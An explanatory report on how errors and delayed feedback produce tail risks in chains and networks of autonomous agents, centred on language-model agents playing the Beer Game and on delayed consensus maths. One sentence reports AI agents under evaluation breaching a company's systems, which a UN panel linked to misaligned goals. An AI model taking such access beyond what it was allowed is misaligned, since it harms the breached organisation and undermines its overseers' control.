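# Tail risks from interdependence and delayed feedback in autonomous multi-agent systems

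## Why reliable agents can make an unreliable system

A multi-agent system is a group of software agents that act on one another's outputs. It can fail even when each agent does well in its own tests, because errors spread between agents and each agent learns the effects of its actions late. Most runs may go well while a few go badly enough to cancel the gains of all the others. The probability and size of these worst outcomes are the system's tail risk. The subject draws on control engineering, supply-chain research, the mathematics of financial loss, the sociology of accidents and, more recently, experiments with agents that run on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

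### Four purchasing agents

Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, put language-model agents into a beer supply chain known in business schools as the Beer Game. The chain has four firms in a row: a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory, each with its own agent. Each week, the first three firms' agents decide how many cases to order from the next firm up the chain, and the factory's agent decides how many to brew.

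All four are operational agents, meaning software agents that take binding actions in a working process. Their orders commit the firm, and no person approves them first. A program that only suggested a quantity to a human buyer would not count.

Coupling is any path by which one agent's action or error changes what another agent sees or does. In a supply chain where only the retailer's agent has data on what shoppers buy, the wholesaler's agent sees only the retailer's orders. If the retailer's agent orders 80 cases when it needs 8, the wholesaler's agent sees demand for 80. Coupling also runs from wholesaler to retailer, since a wholesaler with an empty warehouse ships late and the retailer's stock falls.

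Delay is the time an action's effect takes to reach the agents that must react to it. In the Beer Game, an order takes time to reach the supplier, and the shipment then typically takes two weeks to arrive. One agent's delay also depends on another agent's stock, because a retailer whose wholesaler has run out must first wait for the wholesaler's own delivery.

A feedback loop is a path by which an agent's action influences its own later decisions. In a self-correcting loop, an order leads to a delivery, the delivery refills the stock, and the fuller stock leads to a smaller order. The same four firms also have a self-reinforcing loop, in which a large order drains the wholesaler's stock, deliveries slow down, the retailer's shortage lasts longer, and its agent orders still more.

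A system's topology is the pattern of links between its agents. Here it is a chain, so a disturbance at the shop can reach the factory only through the two agents between them. A central warehouse and the many shops it served would form a star. Agents that all traded directly with one another would form a complete graph.

Gain is the factor by which a disturbance grows or shrinks as it passes through one agent or one link. If sales rise by 4 cases and the retailer's agent raises its order by 6, its gain is 1.5. Four agents in a row with that gain turn a rise of 4 cases into a rise of about 20 at the brewery (4 × 1.5⁴), even though no single agent's reaction looks extreme.

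### Average cost and tail cost

Suppose a firm must choose between two such systems. System A costs 100 in every run. System B costs 90 in 99% of runs and 1,090 in the remaining 1%. B's average cost is 0.99 × 90 + 0.01 × 1,090 = 100, the same as A's, but B is cheaper in nearly every observed run.

Finance has two standard measures for the difference. Value-at-risk (V@R) is the loss that a system exceeds with only a chosen small probability, written α. More exactly, V@R at level α is the smallest number x for which the probability of a loss above x is at most α. Average value-at-risk (AV@R) is the average loss within the worst fraction α of outcomes:

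AV@R_α = (1/α) ∫₀^α V@R_u du

Finance texts also use the names conditional value-at-risk and expected shortfall for it.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 100 | 100 |
| 1% V@R | 100 | 90 |
| 1% AV@R | 100 | 1,090 |
| 5% AV@R | 100 | 290 |

For anyone worried about bad runs, the 1% V@R ranks the two systems in the wrong order. System B's cost exceeds 90 in exactly 1% of runs, so its 1% V@R is 90, which is lower than A's. V@R marks where the tail begins but doesn't measure how large the losses in it are, so B's would still be 90 if a bad run cost a million. V@R can also jump after a small change in probability. If the chance of a bad run rose from 1% to 1.1%, B's 1% V@R would go from 90 to 1,090. AV@R accounts for the size of the losses by averaging them. In the worst 5% of B's runs, one fifth cost 1,090 and the rest cost 90, so B's 5% AV@R is 290.

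A firm that can absorb a loss of 1,090 and runs the system thousands of times has no financial reason to prefer A. The tail matters when a single loss is more than the firm can bear, when the damage is permanent, or when it falls on other people. A firm that would be bankrupted by a loss of 500 has a 1% chance of ruin in each run of B, and about a 63% chance over a hundred independent runs. Long and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in their trials, where agents had lower average costs than human teams but occasionally had runs with very high costs.

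### The series calculation

If a process needs all n agents to succeed, and their failures are independent, it succeeds with probability r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ, where rᵢ is the probability that agent i succeeds. With ten agents at 99% each, that probability is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90.4%, so the process fails in nearly one run in ten.

That drop is mild, and anyone can calculate it in advance. The calculation assumes independence, meaning that one agent's failure doesn't change the probability that any other agent fails. Under this assumption, two or more of the ten agents fail in only about 0.4% of runs, and the probability that all ten fail together is one in 10²⁰. Joint failures usually do the most damage, because the wholesaler's stock can absorb a single bad order at the retailer, while four bad orders at once leave no slack anywhere.

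In practice, agents pass errors on to one another. Suppose each agent still fails 1% of the time on sound input, but 90% of the time on flawed input. An error by the first agent then spreads through all ten in 0.01 × 0.9⁹ of runs, which is about 0.4%, or one in 260. This is a cascade, a sequence in which one agent's failure makes others more likely to fail. The share of flawless runs stays at 90.4%, because spreading affects only runs that already contain an error, so counting flawless runs would not reveal the change. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) makes the same general point, that errors tolerable in isolation could compound in a network of agents.

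Late feedback can cause damage without any agent failing in the ordinary sense. *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987) gives the example of a hungry diner who orders dinner whenever the waiter passes and stops only when food arrives. By then, several more dinners are on their way. Similarly, suppose a purchasing agent's stock is 10 cases short and deliveries take three weeks. The agent orders 10 extra cases in the first week, then 10 more in each of the next two weeks because it still sees the same shortfall. Thirty cases arrive to fill a gap of 10, after which the agent cuts its orders and the supplier's agent faces a slump. Each order matched the shortfall on the day, so a reviewer who checked the orders one at a time would have approved all three. The series calculation leaves out this effect because it treats each agent as acting once and being right or wrong.

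The independence assumption also fails when a common cause, a single fault or event, makes several agents fail together. In the extreme case, ten agents share one weakness and fail only on the same inputs. The system is then flawless in 99% of runs, well above the 90.4% of the series calculation, and in the other 1% all ten agents fail at once. The average number of agent failures per run is 0.1 in both cases, but with a shared weakness the failures occur together, much as the costs of System B do. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) warn that when many applications are built on the same model, a minor defect in it can appear in all of them.

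### Forrester, Sterman and Perrow

The idea that a system can cause its own problems is much older than AI agents. Jay Forrester, an engineer at MIT, applied it to industry in *Industrial Dynamics* (1961), after studying a manufacturer whose production swung violently. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Jay Forrester's Shock to the System*, he traced the swings back week by week through the stocks and orders at every point of the distribution chain, then built a computer model of the firm's ordering policies. In the model, the policies made production unstable even when consumers bought a constant amount. Forrester concluded that ordinary business practice can create disturbances "which are often blamed on conditions outside the company" (quoted in Sterman, 2015, *Booms, Busts, and Beer*).

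John Sterman, also at MIT, tested the human side of this in an experiment reported in his 1987 paper and published in *Management Science* in 1989. People, including students and company executives, played the four roles in the Beer Game. Customer demand changed only once, rising from 4 to 8 cases a week in week 5. From four dozen games, Sterman kept the eleven with consistent written records, which left 44 players. The average team's costs were ten times the benchmark, which he set by simulating a simple ordering rule at its best settings with the same information the players had. Factory orders peaked at 32 cases on average, so a rise of 4 cases at the shop became a rise of 28 at the factory, a gain of 7 over the whole chain.

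To find out why, Sterman fitted the ordering rule to each player's decisions. One number in the rule measures how much weight a player gave to beer already on order, from 0 (the player forgot an order until it arrived) to 1 (the player took full account of it). The best value was 1, but the players averaged 0.34, and only five of the 44 took account of more than two-thirds of the beer on order. Most players also blamed outside events for swings that their own orders had caused. Only 11 of the 48 games were left to analyze, but all 11 showed oscillations that grew up the chain.

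Better decision-makers would solve only part of the problem. In his 2015 chapter, Sterman simulates a single manufacturer whose orders jump by 20% and whose production takes eight weeks. Stock must fall at first because the new output isn't ready, and the firm can rebuild it only by making more than it sells for a while. Production starts peak at more than 42% above their old level, over twice the change in demand. Sterman argues that some amplification of this kind is unavoidable however clever the managers are, because it follows from the delay and the need to refill the stock. With sensible settings, though, his simulated firm settles smoothly instead of oscillating (repeatedly overshooting and undershooting). A more capable purchasing agent could therefore avoid oscillation, but it would still pass its supplier a larger swing in orders than it received.

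In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow drew on accidents in nuclear plants, chemical works and aviation to argue that serious accidents are to be expected in systems that have both complex interaction and tight coupling. Complex interaction means that small faults combine in ways that neither designers nor operators foresaw. Tight coupling means that one step follows another so quickly, and with so little slack, that nobody can intervene. This report uses "coupling" more broadly, to include loose links as well. Perrow's scheme sorts systems into more and less dangerous kinds but gives no probabilities, so it cannot settle whether a particular system is safe enough to use. In Forrester's factories, harm outran the response because the correction came late, and Perrow adds that this can also happen because damage spreads fast.

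### Why the question arises for AI agents

Software agents can place orders in seconds, while the deliveries that would show an order to be wrong still take weeks. Hammond and colleagues argue that firms will be drawn to agents that act without waiting for a person, because such agents have a competitive advantage, and that agents will interact more often as their numbers grow. A developer can also copy one model into millions of instances at little cost. Yet they write that developers build and test today's AI systems in isolation. They also concede that multi-agent systems of advanced AI were still rare in early 2025, and that many of those in use ran in tightly controlled settings such as automated warehouses. Kolt and colleagues treat an AI system's degree of connection to other systems as a central factor in its risk, and expect less severe harm from AI that works in a closed environment.

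The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) gives the example of a lead agent that splits a literature review among several subagents. Dividing the work saves time, but it also lets errors pass from one agent to another. Agents that share a base model or the same tools may also fail in correlated ways. However, the report says that empirical evidence for such failures in deployed systems "remains limited". There are few systematic tests of agent reliability, and they follow no common standard. It is also unclear how far older research on multi-agent software applies to agents that run on language models.

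Having seen few failures is weak evidence that a system is safe, since a system like B looks better than A until its first bad run. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that a local failure could spread across organisational and national boundaries. That press release was about the breach of the company Hugging Face by AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI, and the panel stressed misaligned goals rather than late feedback as the cause.

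## Delay in a chain of agents: how small differences grow

When agents have to wait for the results of their orders, one needless order can grow as it moves up a supply chain, and two runs of the same system that start identically can end very differently. The Beer Game is convenient for studying both effects because its rules are simple enough to work through by hand.

### How the game works

Jay Forrester developed the game to explain puzzling production swings at General Electric, according to *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous*, an earlier article for managers by Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues. In the version that Long and colleagues gave to language models in their 2026 paper, each firm starts the week by receiving the beer its supplier shipped two weeks earlier and the order its customer placed one week earlier. The retailer instead sees what shoppers want that same week. Each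 firm ships what it can and owes the rest as a backlog. Its agent then decides only how much to order.

Each case in the warehouse costs $0.50 a week, and each case of backlog costs $1. The agents can't communicate, and only the retailer's agent sees what shoppers buy. Each agent's prompt lists its stock, its backlog, the order it has just received, the last order it placed and the last delivery it got. The prompt template also has an optional slot for the beer still on its way to the agent. Without that information, an agent sees only the last order it placed, although three weeks of its orders can be outstanding at once.

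### One order too large

Suppose shoppers buy 4 cases of beer every week, each warehouse holds 12 cases, and every agent has been ordering 4. In week 1 the retailer's agent orders 12, even though demand hasn't changed. From then on, each agent orders as much as its customer just asked for, plus enough to bring its stock back to 12, and ignores the beer already on order. Orders can't go below zero, and brewing takes three weeks.

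| Week | Retailer orders | Wholesaler orders | Distributor orders | Factory brews | Cost of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 4 | $24 |
| 2 | 4 | 20 | 4 | 4 | $20 |
| 3 | 4 | 12 | 36 | 4 | $18 |
| 4 | 0 | 12 | 36 | 68 | $44 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 44 | 100 | $92 |

In week 2 the order for 12 reaches the wholesaler, whose stock falls to 4. Its agent orders 20 cases, 12 to meet what looks like higher demand and 8 to refill the warehouse. In week 3 the distributor has 16 cases to fill that order, so it falls 4 behind, and its agent orders 36. Meanwhile the wholesaler's stock is still 8 short, and its agent orders the missing 8 a second time. In week 4 the factory receives the order for 36, falls 20 cases behind and starts brewing 68. The same week, the retailer's unneeded beer arrives, and its agent stops ordering.

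Shoppers have bought 4 cases a week throughout. From one firm to the next, the first large order exceeds that level by 8, 16, 32 and then 64 cases. The excess doubles each time because every agent counts the same cases twice, once as a rise in demand and once as a shortfall in its stock.

The agents would be slow to learn from this mistake because, as the cost column shows, total cost falls for two weeks after it while the warehouses hold less beer. An agent that judged its orders by the next week's costs would conclude that ordering more had worked. The higher costs come in weeks 4 and 5, when the retailer's and wholesaler's agents are already ordering nothing and the factory has 172 cases in its tanks.

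The growth comes from combining a delay with a rule that overreacts during it. If the wholesaler's agent had counted the beer on order and treated the order for 12 as a one-off, it would have passed on an order for 12 and then gone back to 4, and the other firms could have done the same. The rule in this example is cruder than the behaviour of Sterman's human players, who gave beer on order about a third of its proper weight. But Long and colleagues report that untrained language models make the same two errors, overreacting to backlogs and neglecting the beer in the pipeline. Giving the agents pipeline data helped little and often made the swings worse, so missing information can't be the whole explanation.

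### Differences between runs

Supply-chain researchers call the growth in that table the bullwhip effect. They usually measure it within a single game by comparing how much each firm's orders vary from week to week. Hau Lee and colleagues described four causes in 1997: firms infer demand from their customers' orders, place orders in batches, respond to price changes, and order more than they need when supplies are short.

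Long and colleagues measured a different kind of variation. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same agents with the same prompt and the same customer demand will place different orders each time the game runs. Take the factory's order in week 15 from each of 30 runs. The variance of those 30 numbers (the average squared distance from their mean) is the factory's run-to-run variance for that week. In symbols, if q is the order of the firm at tier k in week t, and r numbers the runs, then

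σ²ₖ,ₜ = Varᵣ(qₖ,ₜ)

Agent bullwhip is the growth of this variance, either from one tier to the next in the same week (σ²ₖ,ₜ > σ²ₖ₋₁,ₜ) or from one week to the next at the same tier (σ²ₖ,ₜ₊₁ > σ²ₖ,ₜ).

A chain can have the ordinary bullwhip effect without agent bullwhip. If a factory's output swings between 0 and 40 cases on the same schedule in every run, its managers can at least plan for the swings. The reverse is also possible. If a factory brewed a steady 4 cases a week in half of its runs and a steady 20 in the other half, each run would look calm, and you would have to compare runs to see the problem.

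Outside a laboratory, demand also differs from run to run, so Long and colleagues split the total variance into two parts. With D standing for the path of customer demand over the whole game, the split is

Var(q) = Var(E[q | D]) + E[Var(q | D)]

Here Var(E[q | D]) is the demand-driven part, which measures how much the average order changes when demand follows a different path. E[Var(q | D)] is the decision-driven part, the variance that remains between runs with identical demand. Decision bullwhip is the growth of the decision-driven part along the chain. A perfect demand forecast would not remove it, because the agents would still order different amounts from one run to the next under the same demand.

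### How the gain depends on delay

To explain the growth, Long and colleagues use a textbook inventory policy called the order-up-to rule. An agent adds up its stock and the beer on order, subtracts its backlog, and calls the result its inventory position. It then orders whatever brings that position up to a target. Each week the agent calculates:

forecast = λ × (latest order received) + (1 − λ) × (previous forecast)

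target = θ × forecast + ε

order = target − inventory position

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the forecast follows the latest order. θ is usually the lead time plus one, so that the target covers demand until the next order can arrive. The last term, ε, is the decision shock, which represents anything that leads an agent to set a different target in the same situation, such as treating a stock of 6 cases as alarming in one run and comfortable in another.

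The rule is a reasonable starting point for language models. Long and colleagues observed in their earlier article that newer reasoning models frequently applied it, while older models often gave no coherent reason for their orders.

Suppose the retailer's agent sets its target 10 cases too high for one week. It orders 10 extra cases that week and 10 fewer the next, because the extra cases already count towards its position. If ε has variance σ² and is independent from week to week, this pattern gives the retailer's orders a variance of 2σ².

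The wholesaler's agent then receives an order that is 1 case higher than usual. It orders 1 more case to replace what it will ship. It also raises its forecast by λ, which raises its target by θλ, so its order goes up by 1 + θλ in total. Over the following weeks the forecast sinks back and the agent trims its orders by θλ², then by θλ²(1 − λ), and so on. When inputs are independent from week to week, the variance they cause is proportional to the sum of the squared responses. That sum is the gain in variance for one tier:

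Γ = (1 + θλ)² + θ²λ³/(2 − λ) = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ²/(2 − λ)

Γ is above 1 whenever θ and λ are positive, so every tier amplifies what it receives. Each tier also adds shocks of its own. If these have the same variance σ² everywhere, Long and colleagues prove that the decision-driven variance at tier k is at least

2σ²(1 + Γ + Γ² + … + Γᵏ⁻¹)

The values below are not from their paper. They come from putting λ = 0.1 into the formula.

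| Lead time (weeks) | θ | Gain Γ | Lower bound at the retailer | Lower bound at the factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1.69 | 2σ² | about 21σ² |
| 3 | 4 | 1.97 | 2σ² | about 29σ² |
| 4 | 5 | 2.26 | 2σ² | about 40σ² |

The game corresponds to the middle row, where orders take one week and shipping takes two. If the agents' targets typically vary by 2 cases, the retailer's orders vary by about 3 cases between runs. The factory's orders vary by at least 9, 11 or 13 cases for lead times of two, three or four weeks. Raising the lead time from two weeks to four almost doubles the minimum variance at the factory, even though the agents are no noisier.

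How the agents forecast matters even more than the lead time. An agent with λ = 1 uses the latest order as its forecast. With a lead time of two weeks, that raises Γ to 25 and the factory's bound to more than 32,000σ². As λ approaches 0, agents barely react to recent orders and Γ falls to 1. The factory's bound is then 8σ², because each of the four tiers still contributes 2σ². Long and colleagues highlight this case because agents with very stable forecasts would hardly amplify changes in demand, yet their own inconsistency would still accumulate along the chain.

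### Thirty runs of the same game

Long and colleagues ran the 25-week game 30 times with each model. Shoppers bought 4 cases a week for the first four weeks and 8 a week after that. The coefficient of variation in the table is the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) divided by the mean.

| Model | Mean cost | Highest cost in 30 runs | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
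| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |

A firm that budgeted for GPT-5 mini's average cost would have paid 2.2 times its budget in the worst run. Qwen-3 4B's costs varied less, and its worst run cost less than the average run of either of the other models.

Relative to the spread of each model's runs, though, Qwen-3 4B had the most extreme worst run, at about 3.1 standard deviations above its mean, compared with 2.7 for GPT-5 mini and 2.3 for Llama 4 Maverick. If costs were normally distributed, the highest of 30 runs would lie about 2 standard deviations above the mean on average. One extreme run per model is weak evidence about the shape of the tail, and 30 runs are too few to show how often much worse runs occur.

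The coefficient of variation can also mislead on its own. In a separate set of 20-week games, GPT-4o mini had a coefficient of only 13%, against 42% for GPT-5 mini, although their standard deviations were almost identical, at 891 and 906. GPT-4o mini looked more consistent only because its mean cost was 7,093, more than three times GPT-5 mini's 2,142. Among the other models, Microsoft's Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1-0528 broke basic ordering rules in more than a quarter of cases.

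Long and colleagues plotted every order in the 30 runs of Qwen-3 4B to see where the spread came from. In week 15 the retailer's orders were nearly the same in all runs, the wholesaler's differed visibly, and the distributor's and factory's differed most. The distributor's spread also widened over the weeks. The agents received feedback on their costs throughout, but experience within a game didn't make their orders more consistent.

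Longer games seem to cost disproportionately more. When games ran for 25 weeks instead of 20, a 25% increase, the mean cost was 83% higher for GPT-5 mini and 94% higher for Llama 4 Maverick. This fits the idea that differences build up over time, but the paper describes the delays in the two sets of games differently, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Long and colleagues then held demand at 4 cases in every week of every run. Again, the runs differed little at the retailer and more upstream and later in the game. Demand had also followed an identical path in each of the main runs, so the agents already accounted for all the differences between those runs. The constant-demand test shows that runs can diverge even when demand never changes and the agents have only one another to react to.

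### Why voting didn't help

A common way to make a language model's answers more consistent is to ask it the same question many times and take the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues tried this for every order in the game, with 10 samples per decision and then with 100. Extreme orders and large differences between runs remained in both cases.

They offer two explanations. One is that untrained models lack a sound ordering policy, so extra samples reproduce the same poor reasoning. The other is that voting reduces the noise in each decision without removing it, and the chain amplifies whatever is left.

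The lower bound is proportional to σ², which weakens the amplification argument. If a vote over 100 samples cut σ² by a factor of 100, as averaging 100 independent numbers would, the bound at the factory would fall from about 21σ² to 0.21σ², although the chain would still amplify the remaining noise. If the linear formula described these agents well and voting reduced their noise, the improvement should have been easy to see.

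Poor reasoning doesn't fully explain the variation either. An agent that made exactly the same mistake in every sample would place the same bad orders in every run, so costs would be high but wouldn't vary. Something must make the runs differ, and a small amount of noise could remain after the vote in at least two ways.

Majority voting works poorly when an agent's samples split almost evenly between two readings of the situation. Suppose 52% of the samples give an order of 8 and 48% give an order of 20. With a majority vote over 100 samples, about a third of runs still begin with an order for 20. Voting works well when the samples scatter around one dominant answer.

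The other possibility is that an overreacting policy makes small differences grow every week, as in the worked example. If the gap between two runs doubles every two weeks, cutting the initial gap to a tenth delays large differences by less than seven weeks, which isn't long enough in a 25-week game. Neither possibility has been tested directly. A researcher could test them by putting one agent in the same situation hundreds of times, with and without voting, and measuring the spread of its orders before any feedback begins.

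The rest of the study's results suggest that the policy matters more than the random choice of words. A spending limit and retraining the model on simulated supply chains each narrowed the spread between runs, even though the retrained model still chose its words partly at random.

### How far the formula applies

The proof covers a simplified chain in which orders can be negative and lead times never change. In the real game, an agent that has ordered 13 cases too many can't return them by ordering minus 13 the following week, so the surplus stays in the chain until shoppers buy it.

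A more serious gap is that the model assumes agents count all the beer they have on order, as the order-up-to rule requires. Language models and Sterman's players failed to do this, so the model leaves out the error that caused most of the damage in the worked example. It also leaves out the self-reinforcing loop between shortages and late deliveries, because an agent following the rule looks only at its total position, which a late delivery doesn't change.

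Because of these omissions, the formula accounts for growth along the chain much better than for growth over time. Long and colleagues prove that, in their model, run-to-run variance at a given firm never falls from one week to the next. But with λ = 0.1 and a lead time of two weeks, the factory's variance reaches nearly its full value within five weeks and then stays flat, while in the experiment the spread was still widening well after that.

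The proof also assumes that the shocks are independent of one another, but a language model that is cautious in one week of a game may well be cautious in the next. If shocks in successive weeks have a correlation of ρ, the retailer's variance in the linear model is 2σ²(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.9 that is 0.2σ², a tenth of the value in the table, because an agent that always keeps a large reserve only has to build it once. Neglected orders and shortages probably make the real variance larger than the bound, while persistent habits could make it smaller. The values of 21σ² and 40σ² are best read as illustrations of how much delay matters, not as forecasts for a particular system.

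Two factories' orders can also have the same variance but different tail risks. Suppose one factory's order is always either 10 cases above or 10 below its usual level, while another's is at its usual level in 99% of runs and 100 cases away in the remaining 1%. Both have a variance of 100, but only the second has rare, large deviations. Long and colleagues also prove a lower bound on inconsistency, which can show that a chain is at least this inconsistent but not that it is safe.

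### The comparison with people

The study's headline result is that agents cut costs by up to 80% compared with human teams. The human figures come from games played by more than 100 students at Georgia Tech. Long and colleagues excluded the most expensive game from each average as an anomaly. The excluded games were a 20-week game that cost 208,920 and a 25-week game that cost 79,878.5.

Leaving these games out makes the agents' task harder, because it lowers the average they have to beat. The mean of the eleven remaining 20-week results is 3,207, and with the excluded game it would be about 20,350. If a student misread the rules or a spreadsheet contained an error, dropping these games was right. But a study of tail risk especially needs to explain in detail why it discards extreme results, because a true extreme and a recording error look the same in a table.

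The excluded games change the comparison of tails much more than the comparison of averages. No run of the three models in the 25-week test cost more than 8,912. Even among the games that Long and colleagues kept, two human teams had higher costs, at 14,755 and 11,840.5. The remaining 20-week human costs have a coefficient of variation of about 93%, roughly twice that of GPT-5 mini or Llama 4 Maverick. Part of that spread comes from differences in skill between teams, whereas the agents' runs all used the same model and prompt. On the available numbers, though, the agents' results were fairly steady compared with those of student teams, even if they varied a lot for a machine.

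One row of the human data shows how quickly costs can grow late in a game. The team whose 25-week cost of 79,878.5 was excluded is listed at only 6,258.5 after 20 weeks. If both numbers belong to the same game, as the table's layout suggests, the last five weeks cost more than ten times as much as the first twenty. The 20-week average includes that team, and at week 20 its game would have looked expensive but unremarkable.

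The paper also has some inconsistencies that matter to anyone who wants to replicate it. It attributes the 80% saving to Qwen-3 4B, but the matching result in the appendix, a mean cost of 652, is listed under Qwen2.5 3B Instruct. The same table lists an identical mean of 7,093 for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini. The six remaining 25-week human games average about 6,240 as listed, but the paper reports 6,739. The plots of individual orders still support the finding that runs differ, but these discrepancies make it unwise to rely on the exact size of the advantage over people. Long and colleagues' earlier article reported an advantage of 67%, with Llama 4 Maverick as the best model.

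### Other Beer Game experiments with language models

Several other groups have put language models into the game, but their studies don't replicate agent bullwhip. Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*. They used two DeepSeek and two GPT models and ran each set-up 32 times, for 20 simulated weeks each. Customer demand varied randomly between 0 and 8 cases a week, and the agents knew this. Because the demand distribution stayed the same, each agent could have kept a fixed stock target and replaced what it sold.

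The agents amplified orders anyway. Jiang and colleagues report that order variance rose by 74% to 82% along the chain in the four set-ups where every agent used the same model. Agents trained by reinforcement learning, which contain no language model, also amplified orders, so the effect isn't peculiar to language models. A simple rule-based policy in the same game showed no statistically significant amplification, so a delay doesn't make it inevitable when demand is stable.

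Their measure is the ordinary one, the variance of orders within a game, so it doesn't isolate differences between identical runs. The distribution of their results is still informative about tails:

| Players, without shared information | Median order variance | Mean order variance |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.7 | 39.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.3 | 29.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.1 | 58.5 |
| GPT-5 | 13.9 | 31.4 |
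| People, first laboratory | 20.5 | 8,434 |
| People, second laboratory | 30.9 | 1,148 |

By the median, people and agents behaved much alike, but their means are far apart because a small number of people placed enormous orders. Jiang and colleagues took their human data from earlier experiments by other researchers. Like the Georgia Tech games, these data show a much heavier tail for people than for agents. The agents' results also had a tail. In all four set-ups their mean was more than twice their median, so a minority of cases accounted for much of the total. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5, had lower variance than their simpler counterparts but amplified orders along the chain almost as much.

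*EnterpriseBench* (2026), a set of business tests for language models, includes a 25-week Beer Game with the same delays of one week for orders and two for shipping. Demand jumps from 100 units to 400 in week 2. Fixed equations control the wholesaler, distributor and factory, so one language model's inconsistency cannot feed another's. Repeated runs of such a test could measure how noisy a single agent is, which is σ² in the formula, but not how four such agents behave together.

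In *LLMs for Supply Chain Management*, Wang, Hong and colleagues (2025) varied the agents' attitude to risk and kept the rest of the game the same. Risk-averse agents ordered extra beer to avoid running out, and their orders swung most, especially at the factory. Risk-neutral agents produced almost no amplification. Risk-seeking agents fell in between, because they let their stock run down and then had to place sudden large orders. Each stage in this version could handle at most 20 units a week, which limited how large the swings could get.

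These results suggest one source of the decision shocks that Long and colleagues describe in the abstract. Their prompt asks an agent to minimize costs but doesn't specify how cautious to be. If a model is cautious in some runs and relaxed in others, the same chain will amplify strongly in some runs and hardly at all in the rest. Most runs would then look fine, and the expensive ones would result from a level of caution that no one had chosen.

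## Delay in a network: when more connections raise the risk

Orders in the Beer Game travel one way up a chain, and each firm deals with one customer and one supplier. In many other systems, an agent adjusts to several others at once, and they adjust back. Extra links then help the group correct an agent that has drifted, but they also make every agent react more strongly to information that may be out of date. Control engineers have worked out when the harm outweighs the benefit.

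### The delayed consensus model

Somarakis, Ghaedsharaf and Motee (2018), in *Time-Delay Origins of Fundamental Tradeoffs*, studied a team of robots that must agree on a time to meet. Robot i keeps an estimate xᵢ of the meeting time and keeps moving it towards the other robots' estimates. All the information it uses is τ old, including the information about its own estimate. Random disturbances also push each estimate up and down. In symbols,

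dxᵢ(t) = Σⱼ kᵢⱼ [xⱼ(t − τ) − xᵢ(t − τ)] dt + b dwᵢ(t)

The gain kᵢⱼ sets how strongly robot i responds to its difference from robot j, and is zero if they have no link. Links work equally in both directions, so kᵢⱼ = kⱼᵢ. Each wᵢ is an independent Brownian motion, the standard model of continuous random jitter, and the number b sets the size of the noise.

If the delay is short enough, the estimates would converge on the average of their starting values, but noise keeps them from ever settling. Somarakis and colleagues therefore study the gap between each agent's estimate and the group's current average. An agent fails when this gap exceeds a tolerance c, which for a robot means arriving too early or too late.

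The average also wanders, because no agent has an outside reference to correct it. For n agents, its variance grows as b²t/n, regardless of how they are linked or how long the delay is. The model therefore measures the risk that agents disagree but leaves out the risk that they agree on something wrong.

### Patterns of disagreement

The analysis uses the graph Laplacian, a table with one row and one column per agent. Each diagonal entry is the total strength of one agent's links, and each off-diagonal entry is the negative of the link strength between two agents. Multiplying this table by the list of estimates shows how strongly each agent's estimate is pulled towards those of its neighbours.

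Any disagreement among n agents is a mixture of n − 1 basic patterns, or modes, each of which fades without changing shape. The eigenvalue λ of a pattern is the rate at which it fades when there is no delay. (This is not the forecast weight λ in the order-up-to rule.) In a ring of ten agents with links of strength 1, the slowest pattern has high estimates on one side and low estimates on the other. Neighbours hardly differ, so they correct each other weakly, and λ is 0.38. In the fastest pattern, estimates alternate between high and low around the ring, and λ is 4. In a complete graph of ten agents with the same link strength, every agent responds to every other, and all nine patterns have λ = 10.

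With a delay, the size z of a pattern follows dz = −λ z(t − τ) dt + b dw. Suppose the pattern swings like a wave with a period of 4τ. The correction then lags by a quarter of a cycle, so it pushes hardest just as the pattern passes through zero, and carries it over to the other side. This swing sustains itself when λτ = π/2. Below that value, swings die out. The network is stable only if all its patterns are below it, so the largest eigenvalue sets the limit:

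τ < π/(2λ_max)

λ_max is at most twice the total link strength of the best-connected agent (a textbook result). Any network is therefore stable if the delay multiplied by that agent's total link strength is below π/4, or about 0.79. A ring with unit links is stable at any delay below about 0.39, however many agents it has. The limit for a complete graph with unit links falls as agents are added, from 0.157 for ten agents to 0.0157 for a hundred.

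Stable networks can still fluctuate a lot. To find out how much, let C(s) be the average product of a pattern's value now and its value s later. Noise adds b² to the variance per unit of time and the corrections must remove the same amount, so 2λC(τ) = b². For s between 0 and τ, the equation of motion gives C′(s) = −λC(τ − s), and differentiating again gives C″(s) = −λ²C(s). C is therefore a mixture of cos λs and sin λs, and the two conditions fix the proportions. The variance of the pattern is C(0):

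Var(z) = (b²/2) · cos(λτ) / (λ(1 − sin λτ))

Without delay, the variance is b²/(2λ), so faster correction always reduces it. With delay, the variance is lowest when λτ is about 0.739, less than half the stability limit. Weaker correction lets noise build up, and stronger correction makes the agents overshoot.

### Ten agents in a ring and in a complete graph

The numbers below come from putting ten agents, unit links and b = 1 into the formula, not from the paper. Since all agents in a given network have equivalent positions, each agent's variance is the sum over the nine patterns, divided by ten. The last two columns give the share of time an agent's gap is larger than 3.

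| Delay τ | Variance, complete graph | Variance, ring | Gap above 3, complete graph | Gap above 3, ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.045 | 0.41 | practically never | 0.0003% |
| 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.46 | practically never | 0.001% |
| 0.15 | 1.27 | 0.50 | 0.8% | 0.002% |
| 0.155 | 4.33 | 0.50 | 15% | 0.002% |

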